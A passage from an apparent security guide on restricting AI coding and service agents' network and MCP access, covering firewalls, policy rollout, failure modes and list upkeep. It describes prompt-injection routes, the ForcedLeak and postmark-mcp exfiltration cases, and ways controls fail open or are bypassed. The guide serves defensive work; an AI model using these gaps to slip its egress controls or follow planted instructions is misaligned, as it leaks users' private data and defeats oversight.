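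| Build runner: GitHub's firewall | The agent's container, its local MCP servers and containers it starts | One job | Each job sets its own list |
| Cloud network: AWS Network Firewall | Traffic that the network routes through the firewall | All agents and other software in the network | Routing mistakes can bypass the filter |
| Individual programs: OpenShell | All traffic from one isolated environment | One environment, or all of them under a global policy | A broad entry for programs weakens the rule |

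On a developer's machine, the operating system's sandbox restricts the commands that Codex runs, and the proxy filters the network access the sandbox still allows. The filter can therefore apply on any network the laptop uses, while the developer's other software keeps its normal access. Codex's built-in web search has separate settings, so the domain list for commands does not control it.

Each job behind GitHub's firewall starts on a clean build runner with new rules, so an agent cannot change the rules for the next job. But GitHub states that the firewall provides no organisation-wide policy, so Marlow would have to add its central list to every job's configuration and prevent repositories from replacing it.

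AWS says that an agent's cloud traffic can go through the same central firewall as any other software's. In AWS's example for AgentCore, the agent's browser has no public address, and its traffic passes through the network firewall before it reaches the internet. The firewall reads the host name from the first TLS message, so it must let a basic TCP connection form before it can refuse an unlisted host. AWS's decryption feature includes an option to delay the outbound connection until the firewall has checked the name.

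Filtering depends on the network's routes as well as the list. Without the right return route, replies bypass the firewall. If one firewall serves several private networks, its domain rules by default cover only traffic from the network that contains it, so an administrator has to add the address ranges of the others. AWS's sample system combines the entries for individual repositories into one list that applies to every session.

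OpenShell's rules are the narrowest of the four because they specify which programs may open a connection. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* gives an example entry that lets the package installer `pip` reach the hosts that serve Python packages. Other programs cannot use that entry unless they are listed too. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program the first time it runs and refuses the connection if the file later changes.

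The restriction works well for a single-purpose program but much less well for a general-purpose one. If Marlow listed Python, every Python script the agent wrote could use the entry. OpenShell also accepts a connection from a program if the list includes the program that started it. An entry for the agent application could therefore cover all the shell commands it runs.

### What happens when part of the path fails

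A filter can fail closed in one situation and open in another, so an administrator has to consider each part separately.

| System | What fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's firewall | Squid crashes or hangs | Closed: connections time out |
| GitHub's firewall | The container does not apply its redirect rules | Closed: the rules on the host machine drop direct traffic |
| GitHub's firewall | DNS is unavailable | Closed: programs cannot find any host |
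| GitHub's firewall | Someone with full control of the runner removes the host's rules | Open: traffic bypasses the proxy |
| Codex | A DNS lookup fails or times out | Closed: the proxy blocks the host |
| OpenShell | Evidence of a program's identity is missing or inconsistent | Closed: the supervising program refuses the connection |
| AWS's sample system | The DNS firewall has a temporary fault | Open: lookups of unlisted names succeed |
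| INNOQ's virtual machine | The network rules do not load at start-up | Open: the developer gets a warning, but the agent can connect directly |

GitHub accepts the one gap in its firewall because an attacker with full control of the runner could already read its secrets and change its code. This reasoning holds only if the agent cannot gain that control.

AWS chose to fail open in its sample because agent sessions can last up to eight hours, and a short DNS fault could otherwise end them all. During such a fault, however, a misled agent could reach any HTTPS host because the sample has no second filter for host names. Marlow's coding agent can restart a task, so losing an hour's work would be better than leaving its private code unprotected.

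The INNOQ developer tried to block all of the virtual machine's connections when its rules failed to load, but this also blocked the connection for managing the machine. A flashing warning replaced the block, but it helps only if somebody is watching. For an agent that works unattended, a safer design would allow the management connection and not start the agent until the rules have loaded.

Marlow can test most of these cases on a spare machine by stopping the proxy, restarting the machine and interrupting DNS in turn. After each change, Marlow can try to reach an unlisted host by name and by IP address, over IPv4 and IPv6. If any attempt succeeds, the list is not yet enforced on that route.

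## Delivering the policy and switching on enforcement

Marlow now has rules for its three agents and software that can enforce them. If it started enforcing the rules for everyone at once, it would probably block some legitimate requests that nobody had thought to list. It can catch most of these by logging decisions first, then enforcing the rules for a small group before everyone else.

### The order of work

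| Step | What Marlow does | What the logs should show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Records which tools, MCP servers and hosts each agent uses | Activity from every agent, including those that run unattended |
| Dry run | Sends the traffic through the enforcement point without blocking anything | The same activity, now arriving at the enforcement point |
| Registration | Adds the approved servers and hosts to the registry | No necessary destination missing from the registry |
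| Rules | Gives each agent access to what it needs | Only requests that Marlow wants to refuse among those the rules would block |
| Enforcement for a pilot group | Starts blocking for a few users or agents | Refusals of the test requests, and none of ordinary work |
| Enforcement for all | Adds the other groups one at a time | The same result for each group |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code can export the names of the MCP servers and tools that developers use, which can go into the inventory. An administrator has to turn on the export of these names. The inventory can also include the hosts that shell commands contact, which the proxy logs.

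The dry run should last long enough to include infrequent jobs, such as monthly software package updates. But the list doesn't protect the agents during the dry run, so Marlow should set an end date.

### Google's four steps

Google's tutorial for Agent Gateway uses an example agent that answers questions from public statistics. The reader starts with a dry run, then registers services, writes the rules and switches on enforcement.

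The administrator first creates a gateway that logs decisions without blocking anything. A script registers the Google services that agents commonly need, and the administrator registers the statistics MCP server and its tools. A rule then allows the agent to use the server's search tool. After asking the agent a few questions, the administrator lists every address in the gateway's log.

The log lists three Google services as well as the MCP server. One runs the model, one receives monitoring data and one provides information about the project. The administrator gives the agent access to all three. Without the dry run, the administrator might have permitted only the MCP server and cut the agent off from its model.

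The sample log marks the requests to these services "ALLOWED" before the administrator has granted access to them. In a dry run, "ALLOWED" therefore means only that the gateway let the request through. Google's *Govern your agents* recommends generating a "would have been blocked" report from the logs to find out what the rules would refuse. At Marlow, this report should contain exactly the requests the company wants to refuse.

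To start enforcement in the tutorial, the administrator creates a new configuration and points the gateway's policy to it. In Google's *Set up Agent Gateway*, the administrator only has to remove the line `iamEnforcementMode: "DRY_RUN"`. The tutorial's next step is to test one question that needs only the permitted tool and another that needs the forbidden one. For the first question, the log should show successful requests to the model, the monitoring service and the MCP server, and no refusals.

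Enforcement can also stop an agent from starting. Google's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity* explains that the gateway blocks even Google's internal services, such as logging, unless somebody has registered them and given the agent permission to use them. The guide suggests temporarily returning to a dry run or searching the logs for the blocked hosts. Marlow should search the logs first, because a dry run would remove the protection from every agent that uses the gateway.

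*Govern your agents* recommends a different order, in which the administrator registers destinations and writes the rules before deploying the gateway. This works well for an organisation that already knows what its agents need, because the first log will then contain only what the rules missed. Marlow doesn't know every host its coding agent uses, so an early dry run would be more useful.

Google's dry-run setting applies to a whole gateway, so a pilot group of agents needs its own gateway. For applications on laptops, GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* recommends a pilot on a small group of devices. Marlow can do the same with Claude Code by sending the policy file only to those devices. Anthropic says on one page that Enterprise customers can also give each group different settings from Anthropic's server, but on another that these settings apply to everyone in the organisation.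 Marlow should test whether group settings work before relying on them for a pilot.

### How a policy reaches each machine

Marlow can change its gateway or proxy in one place, but the coding agent runs on forty developers' laptops. The application can fetch its policy from the vendor's server, or an administrator can send the policy through device management software or place a file on each machine. With Copilot, the administrator can also commit the policy to a repository, and the applications fetch it from GitHub.

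| Channel | How fast a change arrives | What a running session does | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's server | Claude Code: at the next start or within about an hour | Claude Code applies most changes without a restart | Anyone with an owner's account. Users can bypass it on machines the company does not manage |
| Device management | Copilot: within about an hour. Codex: at the next start | Copilot needs no restart. Codex keeps the old policy until it restarts | Anyone who controls the management software, or has administrator rights on the machine |
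| File | When the company's software places it. Copilot then needs a restart | Claude Code applies most changes. Copilot keeps the old policy until it restarts | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| Repository | Copilot: within about an hour, or immediately after a restart or new sign-in | The applications check hourly. The cloud agent uses the new policy for its next task | Anyone who can change the repository's main branch |

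OpenAI says that changes to a Codex policy on its server apply immediately. But Codex first looks for a valid copy of the policy on the user's machine, so an old copy could remain in use until it expires. An administrator who urgently needs to withdraw access to a host should check a few machines for the old copy and also block the host at the proxy.

A repository gives Marlow a history of every change and lets a second person review each one. The review helps only if the main branch requires it, since otherwise one person with write access could change the policy for everyone.

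Anthropic describes the settings from its server as "not a security boundary". If a developer edits the copy on a laptop, the next successful fetch replaces it, but some sessions never fetch the settings, such as those in which Claude Code uses a different model provider. An automated job that signs in with a key from Anthropic's separate developer console gets that console organisation's settings, so it could run without Marlow's policy. Marlow can cover such a job by placing a policy file on the machine that runs it.

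A policy file needs protection from the agent as well as the developer. GitHub (2026) requires that the administrator account own Copilot's policy file, that no other user be able to write to it, and that it not be a link to another file. But *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that a machine that never receives the file is unrestricted by it, so Marlow should compare the list of machines that have the file with the list of those that run the agent.

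Some rules can't be delivered through every channel. Marlow chose a fixed set of MCP servers for its coding agent, which requires a file called `managed-mcp.json`. Claude Code cannot receive this file from Anthropic's server, so Marlow has to deliver it through device management or put it in place itself. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud do not read files from the developer's laptop, so Marlow would also need server settings if it allowed those sessions.

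### When the policy is missing or malformed

| System | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | It cannot fetch the server settings but has a saved copy | The saved policy applies |
| Claude Code | It cannot fetch the server settings and has no saved copy | Open: the session starts without them by default, though policies on the device still apply |
| Claude Code | The policy file is not valid JSON | Closed: the application does not start |
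| Codex | It cannot fetch the server policy and has no valid saved copy | Open: the session starts without that policy, though policies on the device still apply |
| GitHub Copilot | The MCP policy is malformed, or the application cannot verify it | Closed: the application blocks it |
| GitLab | A persistent error prevents it from working out the rules | Closed: the agent gets no tools |
| Google's tutorial, dry run | The access service does not answer within one second | Open: the request goes through |

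Unlike the tutorial, Google's current setup guide has a dry-run example that fails closed, so the gateway could block a request during a dry run if the access service failed to answer in time. This lets Marlow find out before enforcement how often the service fails, but Marlow should warn users that the dry run could interrupt their work.

#### Claude Code without its server settings

According to Anthropic, Claude Code fetches its settings when it starts. If a developer signs in then, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. Otherwise, if the machine has no saved copy, the session opens while the fetch continues, so the restrictions may take effect slightly late. If the fetch fails, Claude Code warns the user in interactive sessions and in the desktop app, but a failure in an unattended job may go unnoticed.

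If an administrator sets `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to true, Claude Code exits when it cannot fetch the settings at startup. The administrator must put this setting in a policy on the device for it to cover the machine's first launch. Anthropic can also require an organisation's settings before a session starts, so some customers may see stricter behaviour than the default.

With the stricter setting, developers cannot start Claude Code if `api.anthropic.com` is unreachable. This adds little disruption for Marlow, because its agent needs the same host to reach the model. If an hourly update fails during a session, the setting does not apply, and the session continues with the policy it already has.

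Copilot has a setting with the same name. According to GitHub, when the setting is on, VS Code blocks Copilot's features until it has fetched the policy, while the command-line tool and desktop app restrict the affected operations.

#### Files that the application cannot read

According to Anthropic, Claude Code will not start if a policy file contains broken JSON, even if another source has a valid policy. But if the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator-controlled source supplies a policy, the session starts without one. An administrator could cause this by making the file readable only by the administrator account, so the developer's account should be able to read the file but not change it.

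If only one entry is invalid, Claude Code usually drops it and applies the rest. Dropping an entry from an allow list blocks a host, but dropping one from a deny list could open a host. Claude Code therefore also ignores the managed list of allowed domains while the sandbox's list of denied domains contains an invalid entry.

Anthropic's web console warns about invalid settings but still lets an administrator save them. Marlow should first try each change on a test machine and run `claude doctor`, which lists the entries Claude Code has dropped.

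### Old versions and other applications

A new setting has no effect on a version that doesn't recognise it. Claude Code versions before 2.1.259 ignore `managedMcpServers`, the setting that provides an organisation's servers. Developers with an older version don't get those servers, which is inconvenient but doesn't give the agent any additional access.

The gap is more serious when the setting is a restriction. Claude Code versions before 2.1.273 ignore an MCP lock in a laptop's policy file if the server also delivers a policy, so two developers with the same settings could have different restrictions.

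An administrator can set a minimum version for Claude Code so that older versions won't start. Sessions that are already running continue, and Claude Code ignores the minimum if its value is invalid. Marlow should also use its device management software to check which versions are installed.

GitHub is stricter with its sandbox settings. Once an administrator adds them, GitHub blocks connections from versions of Copilot that are too old to support them, including versions of the command-line tool before 1.0.93. This prevents developers from using an old version to avoid the settings, but those who have not updated lose access to Copilot. Marlow should therefore update the applications before adding the settings.

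Some applications may not support the policy. When GitHub (2026) extended managed settings to its desktop app and cloud agent in July, it warned that any application outside the policy is a gap. VS Code can run Claude and Codex agents, which do not enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Microsoft disables both by default when those settings apply. An administrator can permit them, but they then run without Copilot's MCP restrictions and need their own policy.

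### How OpenAI deployed Codex

On 8 May, OpenAI (2026) described its own deployment of Codex. Its network policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use only OpenAI's cached pages. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, but rules let it run some common, harmless commands outside, such as viewing a proposed code change.

When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the planned action and its recent context. This agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorisation. Other requests go to a person. Using an agent as the reviewer reduces interruptions, but the agent is a model and could make a mistake or be misled. OpenAI's account doesn't report how often the reviewer approves actions it should have stopped.

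OpenAI delivers the policy through its server, device management on Macs, and local files. This lets it keep common rules while testing different configurations with particular teams or environments.

The logs record users' requests, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and what the proxy allowed or denied. When security software reports unusual activity, another AI agent uses these logs to help the security team tell an attack from an honest mistake. OpenAI also counts how often the network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, to find where the rollout needs adjusting.

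Marlow could use this approach for its coding agent, since a developer is usually present to answer approval requests. Its customer-service agent works without anyone watching, so a request could leave a customer waiting. It would be better for that agent to refuse unfamiliar destinations and pass the case to staff.

### An acceptance test for every way out

Before enforcing the policy for everyone, Marlow should test one permitted request and one forbidden request on each route. If an agent doesn't need a route, the test only has to confirm that the route is closed. The table assumes that Marlow has created harmless test data and controls `marlow-test.example`, which is on none of its lists.

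| Agent and way out | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: shell | Download a package from `packages.marlow.example` | Connect to `marlow-test.example` |
| Coding: local MCP server | Call `read_issue` for a test report | Call `delete_repository` for an empty test repository |
| Coding: local server's own connections | Reach the code host | Reach `marlow-test.example` from the server's process |
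| Coding: remote MCP server | Post a note in a test channel | Add a server at `https://marlow-test.example/mcp` |
| Coding: built-in fetch | Read a page on the approved documentation site | Read a page at `marlow-test.example` |
| Coding: browser | Nothing, because Marlow has switched it off | Open any page |
| Coding: vendor-hosted connector | Nothing, because Marlow has switched it off | Load a test connector in the terminal, the desktop app and a cloud session |
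| Customer service: gateway | Refund $1 on a test charge | Refund $750 on a test charge |
| Customer service: direct connection | Reach the model provider | Reach the payments service without the gateway |
| Research: cached search | Find a public page | Make a live search |
| Research: live fetch | Read a known public page | Read an address with made-up text added to it |

These tests should use an ordinary user's account, because an administrator's account may have extra rights. Microsoft advises recording the application, account, type of agent and machine used in each test. It warns that different types of agent may enforce a setting differently, even when it arrives correctly.

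In Claude Code, the `/status` command shows which source supplied the policy, and `claude doctor` shows whether the fetch from the server succeeded. If a test fails, these commands help administrators tell whether the policy never arrived or contains a mistake. For a fixed set of MCP servers, Anthropic suggests checking that `claude mcp list` shows only the expected servers and that trying to add another produces an error about the organisation's policy.

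After every update to an agent application, Marlow should repeat the whole test, starting with a few machines. An update can change what the policy covers even if nobody has edited it. For example, Microsoft plans to remove an older type of agent from VS Code by February 2027, and the replacement handles some device policies differently. Tests that passed with the old agent would not show whether the new one enforces the same rules.

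### What users see

When Claude Code blocks an MCP server, the server can disappear from a developer's tools without any message about the policy. The developer may think the server is broken and spend an hour reinstalling it, or switch to an application the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users which servers a new restriction will block.

Other products give users more explanation. When a tool needs approval, GitLab shows a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. GitLab hides forbidden tools from the agent and does not prompt the user. If the agent's plan needs a forbidden tool, the agent receives an error that mentions the policy. Codex notifies users when it replaces a setting of theirs that conflicts with a managed rule. GitHub lets administrators add a link to a help page, which Copilot's command-line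 tool can show in place of a message to contact their administrator.

If Anthropic's server delivers a new hook, Claude Code asks the developer to approve it in an interactive session, because hooks run commands on the developer's machine. If the developer refuses, Claude Code exits. The request can look suspicious, so Marlow should describe the hook to developers in advance.

For the change to MCP servers, Marlow could send this message a week before enforcement and repeat it on the day:

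> From Monday, Claude Code will load only the code host and chat servers. Any other MCP server will disappear from your list because of this policy. If you need one for your work, ask the security team and tell them what you use it for. Please do not reinstall it or move the work to another agent.

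## Keeping the lists correct over time

Marlow's lists passed their acceptance test the day the company switched on enforcement. They may not be right a year later, because other people own the listed hosts and servers and keep changing them. An entry can become dangerous even if nobody at Marlow has edited it and no request has failed.

### How a correct entry becomes wrong

| What changes | Example at Marlow | How Marlow can notice |
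|---|---|---|
| A domain lapses and a stranger registers it | The library behind `docs.library.example` closes its site | Check domain registrations |
| A service adds a feature that accepts uploads | The documentation site adds a comment form | Review the host again, and look for new kinds of request in the proxy's log |
| The package behind an MCP server changes | The publisher of `issue-server` releases a new version | Pin the version |
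| A tool's description or arguments change | `post_message` gains an argument for an outside address | Compare the definition with the approved one |
| The task ends | The phone team stops using `testphones.example` | Set an expiry date and check when an agent last used the entry |

The new comment form is the hardest of these to detect automatically, because the host name, certificate and owner stay the same. A narrow entry helps. If Marlow's proxy permits only read requests under the site's documentation path, it will refuse a form sent by POST until somebody reviews it.

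### ForcedLeak: a permitted domain that expired

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for AI agents that work with customer records. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw in it, which Noma called ForcedLeak. The agents read enquiries that anyone could submit through a web form, so a stranger could plant instructions in an enquiry. A Content Security Policy limited where a misled agent could send data, but one of the permitted domains had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the domain was for sale for as little as $5.

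SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the domain as Salesforce's own. The domain name, which the news site Salesforce Ben quotes from Noma, contains "salesforce", so someone reading the list would have had little reason to question it.

According to a timeline from Nudge Security, Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and deployed a fix on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September. Salesforce regained the domain and began blocking agents from sending output to any address outside Trusted URLs, a list that each customer's administrator controls.

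The second change limits the damage from similar mistakes, but it gives every customer a list that can go out of date in the same way. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an entry permits the address throughout the customer's Salesforce system, not only for agents, so a lapsed domain could affect ordinary pages too.

Marlow can look up each listed domain in the public registration records, for example once a week. It should disable an entry if the domain is no longer registered, or if the registration date is later than the date Marlow approved the entry, because somebody has then registered the domain again. This check misses a domain that changes owner without its registration lapsing. It also misses a subdomain that still points to an abandoned cloud server, which a stranger may be able to claim.

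### postmark-mcp: an update that turned harmful

In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark, an email-sending service, copied the code of its MCP server and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. That version secretly sent a copy of every email to the developer's own server.

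Koi, the security company that discovered this, says the fifteen earlier versions worked properly. Judging by the dates, that period lasted about two days, although Koi writes of tools that people trust for months before they become malicious. Koi guesses that some 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. The Hacker News counted only 1,643 downloads in total.

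Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had never published its MCP server on npm, so checking the publisher before first approving the package should have kept it off any list. A version pin would have blocked the update for an organisation that had already approved the package. A waiting period might also have worked. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release. If Marlow refused every version less than two weeks old, except urgent security fixes, it would have had the warning in time.

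An outbound proxy would probably not have helped, because the agent's side contacted only a permitted host. The server added an extra recipient to a message, and Postmark's own service delivered it.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it. This stopped new installations, but copies already on people's machines kept working. Koi and Postmark both told users to uninstall the package, search their email logs, and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

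### How often MCP servers change

MCP servers undergo many changes, most of them routine. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, packages or remote addresses, and 40.6 per cent had done so at least once without changing their identifiers. In 370 cases, the server moved to a different host but kept its registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

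Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 75 per cent of entries never changed. The two results are closer than they look because Kraishan's percentage leaves out servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, it is about 21 per cent. Bharti also found that 11.9 per cent of entries changed within 30 days, and that new servers changed several times as often as established ones. Marlow should therefore recheck a newly approved server after a few weeks.

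Both studies measured what the registry publishes about a server, which doesn't include tool definitions, so neither could detect changes in the tools themselves. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, compared successive versions of 515 servers and found that 32.5 per cent of the original tools had changed by the latest version and 22.1 per cent were gone. In their weekly tests of remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent in twelve weeks, so a list can soon contain many remote servers that no longer work.

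An entry that contains a server's full URL is safer if the server moves, because the new host doesn't match and the connection fails until somebody approves it. A list that follows the registry name would allow the new host without a new approval.

### Version pins and fresh approval

Besides pinning a program's version, Marlow can tie its approval of a tool to a hash of the tool's definition, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. When Marlow approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of its name, description and arguments. Each time the server returns its list of tools, the gateway recalculates the hashes. If one differs, the gateway withholds that tool and sends a reviewer the old and new definitions. The gateway has to prepare the text the same way each time before hashing it. In Bharti's own scanner, a difference in the treatment of spaces caused 34 false alarms among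 781.

Administrators generally can't rely on agent applications to ask for approval again when a tool's arguments widen. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that does, although it could not determine the behaviour of two. VS Code keeps the existing approval after such a change, and Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that match the tool's name. A version of the scanner mcp-scan that pinned tool definitions compared only their descriptions, so it gave no warning when a tool gained an argument for an outside address.

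Ameur and colleagues also counted how many approvals different rules would have required across 604 releases of 39 public servers. Their own rule requires approval only when the new definition allows values that the old one didn't, or when the software can't determine whether it does. For example, one real update let the agent choose which shell runs its commands. Every old call still worked, but a rule written for one shell no longer controlled what could run.

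| When the rule asks for approval again | Approvals for existing tools | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
| Any change to the arguments | 1,197 | The same, and rewritten descriptions |
| The arguments may allow something new | 645 | The same, and changes that only narrow the arguments |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 changes that allowed something new |

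The third rule takes little more work than the fourth and catches all 412 of those changes. Many were minor, but the researchers judged that at least 76 affected an argument that controls what a tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. These came from only a few servers. The sample consisted of official and popular servers, so the figures don't show how common such changes are elsewhere.

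The first rule is still better for Marlow, because a rewritten description can contain planted instructions and Marlow has only two MCP servers to check. In the sample, this rule would have flagged about eight tools per update for third-party servers, but about one tool in every three updates for official ones. A reviewer can check all the tools flagged in an update by comparing the two versions once.

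Hashing a tool's definition doesn't detect changes in the code behind it. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two releases of DBHub, a database server, with matching definitions. In read-only mode, the older release accepted a call that changed the database, and the newer one refused the same call. Pinning the version prevents unnoticed code changes on a local server, but for a remote server, Marlow has to rely on narrow credentials and on repeating its tests.

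The DBHub example also shows a drawback of pinning, since the newer version was the safe one. Somebody has to read the release notes and move the pin, or Marlow will keep using versions with old flaws. Marlow should also retest ordinary work after each move. When Liu and colleagues tested models on servers with simulated updates, GPT-5.4 did 13.7 per cent worse than before and Claude Sonnet 4.6 14.4 per cent worse.

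### A record for each entry

An entry such as `api.codehost.example` gives the next reviewer no clue why it is there. Marlow can keep a fuller record in a central file and have a script generate each product's list from it:

```
- server: issue-server
  command: /opt/marlow/issue-server
  version: 2.4.1
  tools_hash: (fingerprint of the approved definitions)
  agents: coding
  reason: reads bug reports and proposes changes
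  owner: developer tools team
  approved_by: security team
  approved: 2026-11-02
  expires: 2027-01-31
```

The owner should be a team, because a person may leave. The reason should name a task, so that a reviewer can check whether it has ended. When the expiry date passes, the script leaves the entry out of the next list. Deny entries also need an owner and a reason, but they should not expire automatically, because that would reopen a route that somebody closed on purpose.

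If the file is under version control, automated tests can check each change before a second person reviews it. The tests can reject an entry that lacks an owner or contains a wildcard in the wrong place. They can also check the test addresses from earlier reviews against the changed list and show which ones it would newly permit. Reviewers can often judge those results more easily than the pattern.

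### The workload of renewals

Suppose Marlow's lists grow to 360 entries and each expires after 90 days. Somebody then has to decide whether to renew an average of four entries a day, or 1,460 a year. If they work only on weekdays, that is 5.6 per working day, which takes nearly an hour at ten minutes each.

The greater danger is that the reviewer stops reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105, including 80 in which the approval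 was automatic.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is closer to Marlow's situation because it is about people who review agents' code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Habit is only one possible explanation, because the agents' code may have improved and the experienced reviewers took longer.

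Marlow can reduce the number of decisions before it asks anyone to make them faster. It can delete entries that no agent uses, and replace a dozen public package hosts with its own copy of the packages. It can also set the expiry date by risk:

| Kind of entry | Entries | Expires after | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts uploads or changes data | 60 | 90 days | 0.67 |
| Other outside hosts | 200 | 180 days | 1.11 |
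| Marlow's own hosts | 100 | 360 days | 0.28 |
| **Total** | **360** | | **2.06** |

This halves the work. The longer periods are reasonable only if software checks registrations and hashes between reviews and triggers an early review when something changes. Reviewing only the entries that have changed most often would be a poor way to save work. In Bharti's simulation of this approach for registry descriptions, rechecking the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20 per cent of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends checking every hash and adding a full review at regular intervals.

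The choices in a renewal request matter too. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants who were offered limited permissions granted one 46.3 per cent of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. A renewal request could likewise include options to keep the entry, restrict it to reading, or let it lapse, and show when an agent last used it. If nobody answers, the entry should lapse. Marlow needs an exception for entries such as the model provider's host, whose expiry would stop every agent. For these, a missed renewal should alert the security team instead.

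*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers still pay attention by watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Marlow could also occasionally submit an obviously faulty request for a test domain it owns and count how often reviewers refuse it.

### What the logs can add and remove

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation | Response |
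|---|---|---|
| Many developers' agents request one unlisted package host after an update | Missing entry | Test the host as if it were new |
| One agent tries several strange hosts after reading a bug report | Prompt injection | Stop the session and examine the report |
| An approved MCP server fails because its address has changed | The operator moved it | Confirm the move with the operator |
| A documentation site starts to receive POST requests | New feature, or an attempted leak | Restrict the entry and investigate |
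| No request has matched an entry for 90 days | The task has ended | Disable the entry, then delete it |

Before adding a host to the allow list, the reviewer has to find the task that needs it. Many refused requests are not enough reason to add it, because an attacker could plant the same instruction in fifty bug reports and make many agents request the same address. A script that added frequently requested hosts would then add the attacker's.

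Past approvals are weak evidence that a host belongs on the allow list. Marlow might want to permanently allow any host that developers have approved ten times. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study that interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what an agent can reach. Putting those choices on a central list would widen access for everyone's agents.

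Software can safely do more on its own when it removes allow entries, because removing one that is still needed blocks work and somebody complains. It still has to account for entries that look unused but serve a job that runs once a year or a route the log doesn't cover. If two entries overlap, the log must record which one matched, or both will appear to be in use. Disabling an entry for a month before deleting it makes mistakes easy to reverse.

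### Emergency denial and rollback

If Marlow learned that an approved server had become harmful, it could not wait for a normal review. One person on call should be able to add a deny entry immediately, with a second person checking it afterwards. The entry should go to the proxy and gateway first, because laptops may take an hour to fetch a new policy. Some products have a switch for this. In Salesforce, an administrator can temporarily disable a trusted URL by deselecting "Active".

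Blocking new installations leaves existing copies running, as the `postmark-mcp` case showed. Marlow also has to stop the server on each machine, replace the credentials it held, and search the logs for what it did before anyone noticed.

If a change to the lists is faulty, Marlow should roll back to the previous version in the repository. That version may predate an emergency denial, so restoring it could reopen the route the denial had blocked. Marlow should therefore keep emergency denials in a separate file that a rollback doesn't change.

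Rolling back an MCP server carries a different risk, because it can change what a call waiting for approval will do. In version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server, a call that creates a repository without specifying whether it is private produces a private one. Kim and Kang showed that the same call produces a public one in version 1.3. If an agent prepared the call under version 1.4 and the server was rolled back to 1.3 before the call was approved, the repository would be public. Marlow should cancel waiting calls before it changes versions, and have its gateway require an explicit value for arguments such as repository visibility.

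### Whether an AI reviewer may approve additions

OpenAI already lets an agent approve some of Codex's individual actions, and Marlow could use an agent to review requests to extend the lists. The best argument for doing so is that human reviewers often miss dangerous actions. In an Anthropic test described on the blog of the company Hyrax, 1,053 testers each encountered a dangerous command among routine prompts, and 13.6 per cent caught it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The human rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

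Those results don't transfer directly to lists, because the testers were answering a stream of small questions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent proposes, but only 3 per cent of single prompts. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people think harder about fewer, larger decisions. Adding an entry to a central list is that kind of decision, provided the workload stays low.

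The classifier also makes mistakes. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's finding that it missed 17 per cent of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic's caution that the classifier does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. A wrongly approved command affects one session, but a wrong list entry applies to every agent until somebody removes it. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each bad request had an independent 11 per cent chance of approval, an attacker who made ten would have a 69 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. Real attempts would not be independent, and an attacker who learned what persuades the reviewer could do better. The reviewer may also read text the attacker wrote, because it has to visit the proposed site or open the package's README file.

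Marlow could let an AI reviewer refuse requests and collect evidence about each one, such as the domain's age and whether outsiders can post there. For an agent that holds no private data, the reviewer could also approve read-only access to documentation sites for a week at a time. The coding agent holds private data, so a person should approve each new host for it. A person should also approve any new tool and any removal of a deny entry.
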